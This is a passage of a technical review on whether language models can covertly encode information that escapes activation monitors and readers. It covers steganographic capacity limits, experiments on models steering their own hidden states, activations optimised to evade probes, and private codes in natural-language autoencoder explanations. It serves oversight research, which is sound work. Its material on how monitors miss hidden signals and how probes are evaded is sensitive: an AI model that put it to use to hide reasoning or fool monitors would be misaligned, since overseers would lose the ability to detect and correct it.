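The inequality sets an upper limit on I(Y;Z) but no lower limit above zero. If an activation determines the answer to a yes/no question whose answers were equally likely, I(Y;h) is one bit, but I(Y;Z) can still be zero. Denamganaï's hint test came close to this case. A probe could partly detect the hint's influence, but the explanations never mentioned a hint.

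The inequality measures the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. Denamganaï notes that an explanation can make a fact easier for a monitor with limited computing power to find. The inequality also assumes that the reader has no other source of information about Y. A verbaliser that started as a copy of a fine-tuned target has some of the target's training in its own weights, so it could report a fact about that training that is missing from the activation it was given.

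### Why a good reconstruction score leaves room

FVE measures variance, so it cannot show how many bits a description leaves out. Suppose 70% of the variance in a model's activations lay along one direction. A description that gave only the position along that direction, as a number with a few digits, would score close to 0.7 but omit everything in the other 2,047 directions.

Suppose that an NLA has an FVE of 0.70 and that a signal it never mentions makes up 1% of the activation's variance and is unrelated to the rest. Reporting the signal perfectly would raise the FVE to 0.71, so training rewards the verbaliser only slightly for mentioning it. An auditor would not notice the missing 0.01, since the FVEs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs ranged from 0.6 to 0.8.

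A standard formula, which *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states, gives a rough idea of how many bits such a signal could carry. If a sender transmits n numbers and each arrives with random, bell-curved (Gaussian) noise, the most that gets through is

½ · n · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the signal's variance divided by the noise's. For a receiver that cannot predict the rest of the activation, the rest acts as noise. A signal with 1% of the variance, spread evenly over 2,048 numbers, has s = 1/99 and carries about 15 bits. That is enough to pick one of about 30,000 messages agreed in advance.

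The same 1% could carry more in directions where the activation normally varies very little. If 100 such directions together had only 0.01% of the ordinary variance, s would be 100 and the signal could carry about 330 bits. Reporting it would still add only about 0.01 to the FVE. Real activations are not Gaussian noise, so neither number is a limit on what a real target could do, but they show that signals with the same effect on FVE can carry very different numbers of bits.

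### Going unnoticed

Anyone who looked at the activations themselves could easily find the 330-bit signal, because it makes some directions vary about a hundred times more than usual. A covert signal has to stay out of the reader's report and also leave the activations looking normal.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a precise meaning to looking normal. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent messages and P_S the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. The relative entropy between them is

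D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε. Under such a scheme, a warden who never makes a false accusation will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε. If ε is 0.1, the warden misses it at least 93% of the time.

This protection weakens as more messages are sent. When the messages are independent, their relative entropies add, so a hundred activations at 0.1 each give a total of 10. The warden's guaranteed miss rate then falls from 93% to about 0.1%. Over a long series, the best statistical test does about as well as the bound allows.

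Cachin also shows that processing a message cannot increase the relative entropy. So an overseer who sees only a reader's explanations never has more statistical evidence of a hidden signal than one who tests the activations directly, and may have much less. A signal could leave every explanation unchanged and still be detectable with a simple check of the activations.

However, the overseer can run such a check only with a good idea of what innocent activations look like, and Cachin warns that the whole approach depends on this kind of knowledge. If prisoners normally exchanged random bits, they could hide an encrypted plan perfectly because it would also look random, but no warden would let them send random bits. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty with models' written reasoning in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM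 Monitoring*. To collect innocent examples, an overseer would already need to know which examples contain nothing hidden. An overseer collecting activations from a suspected target would face the same problem.

### The square-root law

Because the evidence adds up, a sender who uses more positions has to signal more faintly at each one. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, worked out the consequences for real-valued signals in noise, which are closer to activations than letters are. If s is again the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and s is small, each position contributes about

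- 0.72 · s bits of message
- 0.36 · s² bits of relative entropy, which help the warden

If a sender hides a signal of strength s in each of n positions, the length of the message grows with n · s and the warden's evidence grows with n · s². To keep the evidence constant as n grows, the sender has to reduce s in proportion to 1/√n, so the message grows only with √n. With 100 times as many positions, for example, the signal must be ten times weaker and the message is ten times longer. The number of hidden bits per position therefore falls towards zero as n grows.

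Suppose the warden does only slightly better than guessing, so that its rates of false alarms and misses add up to 0.9 (guessing gives 1). If the receiver's noise is the same as the warden's, the sender can hide about 0.2 · √n bits in n positions, according to Bash and colleagues' formulas. If each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation counts as a separate position, one activation could carry about 9 hidden bits and a hundred could carry about 90. Reliable decoding would require some redundancy, which would reduce these amounts.

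Experiments support the law, but they used digital images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in images against four detection methods and found close agreement with the law.

The law depends on several assumptions, and some fit activations badly:

- The hidden message changes the statistics of what the sender transmits. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) contrasts this with perfect hiding, where capacity grows in direct proportion to the number of positions. Its proof also assumes that each symbol depends only on the one before and that the sender makes each change independently. In a transformer, an activation can depend on all the text so far.
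- The warden knows what normal messages look like. An overseer with a poor model of normal activations would let more through.
- Both the receiver and the warden get noisy copies. If the warden's copy has no noise, Bash and colleagues point out, the sender cannot hide anything. If only the receiver's copy is free of noise, the limit in ordinary steganography rises slightly, to √n · log n.

The law has exceptions even where these assumptions hold. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites a channel based on the timing of items in a queue. The rate of hidden communication over this channel does not fall towards zero, provided the two sides share a long enough secret key.

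The assumption about noise matters for language models because an overseer who has the original model can run it on the same text and calculate its activations with almost no noise. Any difference in the target's activations would be visible. But if the developer has since fine-tuned the target, its activations will also differ for ordinary reasons, and a signal could be hidden among those differences. Running the target again does not help, because that would reproduce the signal.

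The square-root law limits long messages much more than short ones. A target would need a great many positions to send a copy of itself a detailed plan, but it could indicate whether it was being tested by spreading a single bit thinly over a long transcript.

### What the activation can spare

The target's later layers use the same activation to produce the text, so a signal that interferes with that process will change the text. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the NLA's explanation to be about a mouse, converted the edit into a change to one activation, and applied it. The model switched to a rhyme like "mouse" about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, including one that ended with a note that it was meant to be slightly humorous.

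The researchers in that experiment wanted to change the output, whereas a covert signal would need to leave it unchanged. The target would therefore have to use directions that mostly don't affect its later layers, or variations small enough not to change the output. How much control models have over their activations is a separate empirical question, but any control they have must work within this constraint.

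An activation is also limited by its input because, as Denamganaï points out, the text so far determines every activation once the weights are fixed. A hundred tokens of ordinary prose carry about 300 to 400 bits, so an activation at the end of them cannot carry more than that about the text, even if its 2,048 numbers have room for 32,768 bits. A target therefore cannot hide anything that it did not get from the text or from its training. An overseer with the weights could in principle work out everything in the activations from the transcript, but nobody knows how to do that analysis, so overseers use readers.

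A receiver also has to know how to decode the signal. In Bash and colleagues' proof, the sender and receiver share a codebook hidden from the warden. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* reports that in a broad class of channels the required secret grows with √n, and that no secret is needed if the receiver's channel is better than the warden's. A copy of the target could have a better channel if it received activations directly while the overseer saw only a reader's explanations. If the copy saw only the explanations, it would have the same text as the overseer, so it would need some other advantage, such as sharing the target's way of interpreting particular words.

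Agreeing on a code while someone is watching is hard. *A square root law for active wardens* finds that a warden who can alter messages can indefinitely delay the first successful exchange between parties who have not agreed on a key in advance. Kuratov and colleagues' vectors needed no prior agreement, because the frozen model decoded them without any training. But the researchers had found those vectors by testing them on that same model. A target cannot do this while it is computing an activation, so it would need to have acquired its code earlier, most likely in training.

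### Which numbers are measurements

Only one of the main figures for how much information a vector or an explanation can carry is a direct measurement, and the vector it measured did not come from a target model.

| Quantity | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One vector of 2,048 numbers | 32,768 bits | Upper bound from counting |
| Text recovered from one fitted input vector, Llama-3.2-1B | about 2,120 bits | Measurement by Kuratov and colleagues |
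| Any text of 500 tokens | about 8,500 bits | Upper bound from counting |
| 500 tokens of ordinary English | about 1,500–2,000 bits | Estimate from the same measurements |
| Signal with 1% of the variance, spread evenly | about 15 bits | Calculation that assumes Gaussian noise |
| Signal in one activation that a warden can barely detect | about 9 bits | Calculation from the formulas of Bash and colleagues |

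None of these studies measures a covert rate against a reader, meaning the number of bits per activation that a receiver can decode from a working target while the reader's reports reveal nothing. Kuratov and colleagues' experiment had no overseer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording explanations and checking whether FVE fell, which can reveal a code but doesn't measure its size in bits. Anwar and colleagues quantify hidden content in written reasoning, but their "steganographic gap" measures how much that content improves the receiver's performance on a task, rather than its size in bits.

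## Can a model shape its own hidden states, and do monitors notice?

A sender can use spare room in an activation only if it can choose what goes there. Experiments since 2025 show that language models have some control over this. When told to think about a concept while writing about something else, most models represent it more strongly, and when told to leave it alone, they return it to about its normal level. They do much worse when they have to change a score by trial and error. In the study that tried this with safety monitors, no model learned to lower the score. In all these experiments, the researchers openly asked for the change, so the results show what models can do on request but not whether they would do it unasked.

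### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing or not to think about it. Lindsey then compared the activations on the copied words with a direction representing the concept. Researchers find such a direction by recording the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average activation for the same request about many other things.

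All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The difference between the two conditions typically appeared in the second half of the layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, it was still present at the last layer, as if the model was close to writing the word.

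Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none, so the effect does not come just from the word appearing near a "not". Lindsey cautions that this control may not require awareness of internal states. The model may be using the mechanism it would use to write about aquariums, without producing the text.

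Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Claude can also do small calculations this way. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, though neither number appeared in the text.

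The J-lens picked up a concept less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when Claude was told to focus on it. Even when Claude was told to ignore the concept, the J-lens picked it up more often than when the prompt did not mention it, where the rate was about zero. Psychologists know a similar effect in people, who find it hard not to think of a white bear after being told not to. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, reports that the words "damn" and "failure" also often appeared in the readings when Claude failed to keep a concept out.

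A model seems able to change only a small part of its activations on request. The J-lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of an activation's variance, and Anthropic reports that Claude has trouble changing patterns outside those directions.

### Control by trial and error

In Lindsey's test, the prompt names the concept. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) leaves the concept unnamed and uses a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it, often without knowing what it measures.

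In the version for language models, a Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 model reads up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 based on the model's own activations. To compute a label, the software averages the activations over the sentence, measures how far the average points along a chosen direction, and converts the result to 0 or 1. The model then has to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit control task, it writes a new sentence. In the implicit control task, the researchers insert a randomly chosen sentence as the model's response, so the model can only change how it processes that sentence.

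Ji-An and colleagues measured the effect as

d = (average score when imitating 1 − average score when imitating 0) / standard deviation

The models had some success at both tasks, but the implicit effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. They did best with a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, and they did better with directions that explain a lot of the variance than with those that explain little. Their control was imprecise. For some of the high-variance directions, prompts aimed at the direction usually shifted activations along it less than prompts aimed elsewhere did. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small subspace of their activations, which fits the later J-lens results.

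*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model could pass the explicit test without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, the model can infer the pattern from the text alone and write another sentence about kindness, which will give its activations the right label. The implicit test has a similar weakness. The model may be preparing a kind sentence of its own when the researchers substitute theirs, and its activations may reflect that preparation. Lindsey makes the same criticism and accepts that it also applies in part to the aquarium test.

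A probe would be wrong in either case, but the difference matters to an overseer who also reads the output, because a model that changes its activations by changing its words leaves those words in the transcript. Ji-An and colleagues expect evasion in practice to look more like explicit control, since models normally choose their own words, though the words would still have to pass checks by people and programs.

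Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn, which they were meant to maximize. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truthfulness. In some sessions a high score meant that the activations looked more positive, in others more negative, and in others the score was random. A model that controlled its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two cases. In one typical set of results, from the middle layer on the sentiment data, the probe's output drifted upwards in all three cases.

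Statistical tests found a difference in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings, across four models, three datasets and five layers. Half of the 120 tests examined the model's own description of the sentence, not its activations. The positive results clustered in the sentiment data and in one model, Qwen3-8B, and every effect was small (d below 0.5). Aoki and colleagues add that failing this test does not prove that a model lacks the ability, since the task is hard.

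### A benchmark of 25 models

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran Lindsey's copying task on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten harmless named concepts, such as bread, and kept only the trials in which the model copied the sentence correctly. For each trial, they measured how far the activations extended in the concept's direction.

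The paper scores six kinds of control. Dial Rank is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect order. The other five are measured in standard deviations, based on how much the measurement varies from sentence to sentence or between comparable conditions when the prompt has no instruction.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raise a named concept | 0.74 to 16.06 |
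| Suppress | Push it below its normal level | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Put four requested intensities in the right order | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Place it in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Raise it even on the least affected type of word | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Concentrate it at a requested layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues first convert each result s to a number p. For Dial Rank, p = ½ + ½ · s. For the others,

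p = ½ + ½ · s/D

where D is the result that counts as full control. The overall score is

S = 2 · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ · p₆)^(1/6) − 1

so 0 means no control and 1 means full control on all six. Multiplying the numbers means that a model cannot make up for one weak result with one strong one.

Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. For three of the measures, Kowalski and colleagues set D just above the best result in their own sample, so the scores are not percentages of a known maximum. Suppress and Layer Targeting lower every score because even the best models score near zero on them. A model with full marks on the other four measures and zero on these two would get 0.59, so Llama 3.1 8B is close to the highest score possible without them.

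Suppress gives credit only for pushing a concept below its normal level. To hide a concept from a monitor, a model would only need to bring it down to that level, which most of the models did. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of this ability.

Larger models did not score higher. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.346, well below its smaller relative, and GLM 5.2, the largest model tested, scored 0.271. Ji-An and colleagues had seen larger effects in larger models, but only in two older families and on a different task. In most families, the newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training for step-by-step reasoning may be responsible, or that newer models may control their hidden states in ways the measure does not detect. If the second explanation is right, the low scores of recent models are weaker evidence that they lack this control.

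Control did increase during training. Two Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, scored between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in training, about 0.38 at the end of the main phase and about 0.40 to 0.42 after fine-tuning. Neither model was trained for this ability at any stage. The trend is clear, but the individual scores are rough. They have no confidence intervals, and one intermediate version copied the sentence correctly in only 41% of trials, so its score depends on fewer than half of them.

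Models had only coarse control over where a concept appeared. They controlled it better at the end of a sentence than at the beginning or middle, but could not switch it on or off at a precise word. For example, they failed when asked to think of something only on punctuation or only on adjectives. No model could concentrate a concept at a requested layer. In 19 of the 25 models, Engage was strongest in the last 15% of the layers. The concept was also strongest on punctuation and on words like "the", perhaps because the model needs less of the activation there to produce the right text.

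Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether a concept weakens in a model's hidden states as its task gets harder. Gemma 3 27B worked on 800 algebra problems at five levels of difficulty while instructed to think of one of 30 concepts. Without the instruction, its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The concept's strength fell only slightly with difficulty, and the data are consistent with no fall. Thinking of the concept did not measurably lower accuracy at any level. The experiment tested only one model adding an irrelevant concept, which may be much easier than removing a relevant one.

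### Separating the writer from the model

Aoki and colleagues had suspected that Ji-An's models succeeded by choosing suitable text. In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested this directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. One model, the writer, produced sentences to try to raise or lower a score computed from the activations of another model, the subject, as it processed them. Sometimes one model played both roles. If models can use access to their own activations, they should move their own score further than another equally skilled model can.

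The researchers used 42 different scores and made most of them hard to guess from the text. Some measured the activations along random directions, for example, and others measured how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. On their scale, 100 points span the 1st to the 99th percentile of scores for ordinary sentences. They paired each session with one that used random scores, to remove changes that would have happened anyway.

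After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models had hardly moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so their success gives no evidence of special access to their own activations. They had apparently learned which sentences shift the scores.

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, which leaves only the model's processing to change. For each model they calculated

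(real − random when asked to raise the score) − (real − random when asked to lower it)

A positive result means the scores moved in the requested directions. Seven of the ten models showed no control. Of the other three, Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.8 points after 30 turns, Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4.

The last experiments used safety monitors. The researchers trained probes for six properties, including deceptiveness, false statements and immoral actions, and had eight models repeat sentences that the probes flagged. No model learned to lower a monitor's score. Qwen3.5-27B managed to raise it by about one point, but only when the prompt did not explain the score. When the prompt explained the score and suggested how to change it, asking for a lower score raised it in some models. Letting the models reason in writing before each sentence brought no lasting improvement.

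The monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. An auditor who compared only the first and last scores could easily have mistaken this drift for a model learning to control its activations.

### A named concept against a score

Both groups held the text fixed, but their results differed greatly in size. In 20 of Kowalski's 25 models, the concept rose by more than five standard deviations. Baldelli's models moved a score by only 1.8 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation if the scores in the reference sentences follow a bell curve.

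Much of the difference comes from what the model has to work out. When a prompt names bread, it activates the model's representation of bread, and the model only has to keep it active. A prompt such as "Score: 43" doesn't indicate what to represent, so the model would have to notice which small changes in its processing came before higher scores and repeat them. Most of Baldelli's scores also tracked directions with no obvious meaning, which Ji-An's study and the J-lens work suggest models have little control over.

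A model can do well on one of the two tests and poorly on the other. Qwen3.6-27B was one of the three models that responded to feedback, but its benchmark score of 0.136 was the third lowest of 25. Keeping a named concept active and learning from a score are probably separate abilities.

This does not explain why models failed against safety monitors when the prompt named the property. They probably failed because the sentence itself contained the property. Kowalski's models had to stop thinking of bread while copying an unrelated sentence. Baldelli's had to make a deceptive sentence look honest while repeating it, which meant pushing a property below the level that the text produces. The Suppress results show that models can hardly do this even with bread. The studies agree on this point, as Baldelli and colleagues note. Models can return a concept to its normal level, but the text largely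 sets that level.

### Hiding a concept or not thinking of it

In Kowalski and colleagues' experiments, both probes and language-model readers often did not detect a concept that the researchers had told the model not to think about. This was evasion only if the activations still contained the concept in a form that mattered. If the model had stopped representing it, the monitors' negative results were correct.

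The monitors read only the activations on the copied words. By Kowalski and colleagues' measure, most models had brought the concept back to its normal level on those words. But the measure combines an activation's direction with its length. In Gemma 3 27B, activations in the later layers still pointed slightly towards the forbidden concept, but they were also shorter, which cancelled the effect on the measure. Oracles and NLAs discard the length, so they probably still received a trace of the concept. The trace was weak, and the readers were not very sensitive. Even when the model was told to think about the concept, its NLA mentioned the concept in only 32% of trials.

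Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, argue that forbidden concepts remain in the activations. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that detected a concept the prompt told the model to avoid, even when the model avoided it in its text. Their main evidence comes from activations averaged over all the tokens, including the prompt, which contains the forbidden word, so a probe could be detecting that the model had read the word. When they used only the last token, the signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas it stayed high if the prompt asked for the concept.

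The probes still detected the concept when prompts ruled it out by describing it instead of naming it, so recognition of the word alone can't explain the result. This doesn't show that the model went on using the concept, because reading the description would also activate it.

The activations on the instruction still contain the information, and later tokens can draw on them through attention. A person reading the prompt could also find the concept, and Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary transcript monitor would catch this kind of suppression immediately.

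A stronger test would give the model a reason to use the concept. The model can forget bread and still copy a sentence about a bus, but it has to draw on a deceptive plan to carry it out. Gurnee and colleagues tested the removal of a concept in use by asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-lens showed "spider" partway through, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active J-lens directions altogether, Claude still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero.

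A model that cleared a plan from this part of its activations might therefore be unable to use the plan until it retrieved it again. To use the plan while hiding it, the model would have to represent it in a way the monitor cannot read. None of the instruction experiments tested whether models can do this. They show that models can influence what they represent, which is a weaker ability.

### Activations optimised against a probe

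Optimisation is more powerful than instruction because it can adjust to the monitor's measured responses. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that activations optimised against probes can defeat them while the model continues the harmful behaviour. Avoiding the monitors lowered the model's performance on a complex task, writing database queries in SQL.

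These are obfuscated activations in the full sense, since the harmful behaviour continued and the model must still have been doing the computation behind it. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect to optimising a single input. Baldelli and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Neural Chameleons*, in which a fine-tuned model evaded monitors that had not been used in its training. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a probe just because nobody has attacked that particular probe.

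Bailey and colleagues call the loss of performance an obfuscation tax. Such a loss would make sense if the monitor reads the same features that the model needs for its task. A model could have much less freedom to rearrange its activations on a hard task than on an easy one. Monitors would then be most reliable for the most demanding misbehaviour, but results from one task are not enough to establish this.

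### Which results should carry over to language-model readers?

The results on suppression by instruction apply most directly to models that read activations. If a model has stopped representing a concept at some positions, no monitor can recover it from the activations there. Where a faint trace remains, as in Gemma 3 27B, a more sensitive reader might still find it. Instructions can also make a model represent bread while it copies a sentence about a bus, so a reader may correctly report a concept unrelated to what the model is doing. An auditor therefore can't assume that an innocent topic in an explanation accounts for the model's behaviour.

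Bailey's result concerns probes and similar detectors, but a similar result should hold for language models that read activations ("readers"). A linear probe calculates one weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so anything that changes this sum enough changes the probe's output. A reader passes the activation through many layers and can combine several signs of deception. Activations altered to evade one probe might still contain other signs that a reader could describe, which is a good reason to use both.

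But a flexible reader can still be easy to fool. Its training on ordinary activations does not prepare it for activations that someone has altered on purpose. Readers also start from a lower detection rate than probes. In Denamganaï's hint test, a probe found some evidence of the hint's influence, but the reader's explanations never mentioned it, so an adversary would not have needed to hide it. A probe for a known danger is also much easier to calibrate than free text, because it outputs a number. The overseer can set a threshold and measure the false alarm rate.

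One advantage of an oracle over a probe or an NLA is that the auditor can choose the question after the activations are fixed. Whoever shapes the activations must prepare for questions about the goal, the user, the next step and anything else the auditor might think of, whereas the task of a probe or an NLA is known in advance. This advantage is limited in practice because oracles tend to guess, so an auditor who asks a hundred questions will probably get some alarming answers about a harmless model.

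Readers can also use activations from more layers and positions. In *Telling FIBS*, the oracle received activations from all 64 layers at every position of the input, whereas the probe read six layers over the last exchange. A model would have difficulty altering all of these consistently, since instructed control is concentrated in the deep half of the model and cannot be aimed at a single layer. But more input does not guarantee better answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave oracles more layers along with three other improvements, and found only marginal gains in capability.

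Evading a reader could reduce a model's performance more than evading other monitors. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into Claude's activations, Claude could usually name it from the part that lies along a few J-lens directions, but only rarely from the rest. A reader starts as a copy of the target and receives activations in a similar way, so it may rely on the same part. Claude also needs this part for multi-step reasoning. If both are true, hiding a plan from a reader would interfere with carrying it out. However, readers undergo a lot of further training and could learn to use other directions. Performance also wouldn't suffer if the reader would have missed the plan anyway, because the model wouldn't need to hide it.

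How much of this matters depends on who is trying to mislead the reader. An outside attacker with an open model's weights can easily train a probe from labelled examples and use it as a stand-in for the overseer's probe. Training a reader takes more resources, but readers for several open models are public, so this is a modest barrier. Torrielli and colleagues also point out that an oracle and its target can differ only in their adapters. In that case, someone who has the target already has most of the oracle. The attacker would still not know which layer, positions and questions the auditor uses, but the *Neural Chameleons* result is a reason not to rely on this ignorance.

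A developer has all the access an attacker could want, and rewarding a model for clean reports would optimise it against the reader, even if the developer didn't intend it. The results on probes seem most likely to carry over to this case. Text gives a noisier signal than a probe's score, which may slow the process, but the model would still be rewarded for clean reports. Kowalski and colleagues recommend not training models against activation monitors, or against their own benchmark, because the training could hide the ability instead of removing it.

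The target model has the least access to the reader. In ordinary use it cannot see the reader's weights or reports, or try several versions of an activation before choosing one. Even when Baldelli and colleagues showed their models the monitor's score after every turn, none learned to lower it. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters. Larger models could do better, but they would usually not see the score.

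## Can a reader's explanations carry a private code?

An NLA's explanations can carry a private code, wording that its reconstructor has learned to decode but that misleads a person. The reconstruction objective doesn't prevent this, and it can happen without any change to the target model. Codes appeared in all five runs of a small synthetic experiment, but tests on NLAs for real language models have found only weak signs of them. In the one released NLA audited claim by claim, most of the specific claims, true or false, seem not to affect the reconstruction.

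### Why training allows a code

The verbaliser earns a reward when the reconstructor turns its text into a vector close to the original activation. A true sentence, a false sentence and a string of random characters all earn the same reward if the reconstructor turns them into the same vector.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor also adapt to each other. Suppose the verbaliser happens to write "market" slightly more often for one group of activations. The reconstructor learns to associate the word with that group, even if none of the original texts mentioned a market. The verbaliser then gets a higher reward for using the word consistently.

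A toy example shows how far this can go. Suppose a target has only two activations, which are equally common. It produces (1, 0) when it takes its situation to be a test and (0, 1) when it takes it to be routine work. An honest verbaliser writes "test" for (1, 0) and "routine" for (0, 1). The reconstructor turns "test" into (0.8, 0.2) and "routine" into (0.2, 0.8), so each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Always guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.5. The FVE is therefore

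1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84

Now let the verbaliser swap the two words, and let the reconstructor swap them back before it reads them.

| Activation | Honest explanation | Swapped explanation | Reconstruction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a test | "test" | "routine" | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 1), routine work | "routine" | "test" | (0.2, 0.8) |

The reconstructions are identical, so the FVE is still 0.84, but a person who reads the swapped explanations is wrong every time. The problem shows up if the original reconstructor is run on the swapped text. It turns "routine" into (0.2, 0.8) when the activation was (1, 0), which gives an error of 1.28 and an FVE of −1.56.

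### The general result

Denamganaï proved that the same is true of every reversible rewriting. Let σ be a rule that replaces each possible text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement. The new verbaliser writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z. The new reconstructor undoes the replacement and then does what the old one did:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

Every activation leads to the same reconstruction as before, so FVE and any other score that only compares activations with their reconstructions are the same for both NLAs.

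A companion result concerns the monitor, a person or program that reads the explanations to judge which accounts of the target are true. A monitor that reads the rewritten explanations does exactly as well as one that reads the originals but misinterprets every text according to σ. Its success therefore depends on whether it interprets words the way the NLA uses them. If σ is random, the monitor learns no more from the explanations than from unrelated text. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person can learn anything true from an explanation.

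The proof shows that such NLAs exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. Denamganaï notes that better reconstruction might still correlate with better explanations among the NLAs that people actually train. The penalty on drifting wording is separate from the reconstruction score, so an NLA that swapped two common words would still incur it.

Moving from English to a swapped code should also be difficult. In the toy example, FVE would fall from 0.84 to −1.56 if the verbaliser swapped its words before the reconstructor had adjusted, so training that improves the score in small steps is unlikely to produce the swap. A code should form more easily in words that initially give the reconstructor no information, because the NLA can put them to a new use without lowering its score.

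### Garbled text and rewording tests

Some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced garbled text, an extreme version of this drift. They added the warm start because of it and did not see it again in later runs. Even in the successful runs, though, the writing got steadily worse. They still think an NLA would probably hide information in its text eventually if it were optimized strongly enough for reconstruction.

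They also tested whether their trained NLAs depended on hidden features of the wording by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling the bullet points or translating the text into French before giving it to the reconstructor. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore does not depend much on particular English words or on the order of the points.

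A code can also use the content of a claim rather than its wording. If an explanation uses the word "market" to convey something unrelated to markets, a French translation will contain "marché", and a reconstructor that handles French can still decode it. Rewording tests can therefore detect a code in the phrasing but will mostly miss one carried by false claims.

Two other changes lowered FVE substantially. One rewrote each explanation to remove contradictions, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected these losses because both changes remove information, and they do not treat them as clear evidence of a code. The result for contradictions is still hard to interpret, because contradictory claims could help the reconstructor in two ways. They could convey uncertainty, as when an explanation names two possible rhymes, or the reconstructor could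 have learned to decode statements that make no sense to a person.

### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a July 2026 audit, tests individual claims. It scores a reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the activation, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales the score:

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. To test a claim, the audit replaces it with a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation unchanged and measures how far r falls. The audit calls the claim "grounded" if r falls by more than a chosen threshold, which shows that the claim affects the reconstruction but not that it is true.

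The replacement must leave nearby text unchanged. One language model that wrote these edits often changed that text too, and only 68% of its edits were valid. The extra changes made claims appear about seven times more grounded than they were, so the audit used another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

A claim that is both grounded and false might belong to a private code, or it might help the reconstruction because it is close to the truth. For example, if a text is about a fox and the explanation contains "wolf", changing "wolf" to "teapot" will probably harm the reconstruction because wolves resemble foxes. To tell the two cases apart, the audit gives the same explanations to a reconstructor that has never seen this verbaliser's output. That reconstructor should still benefit from "wolf" but should not be able to use a private code.

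### Private codes in synthetic stories

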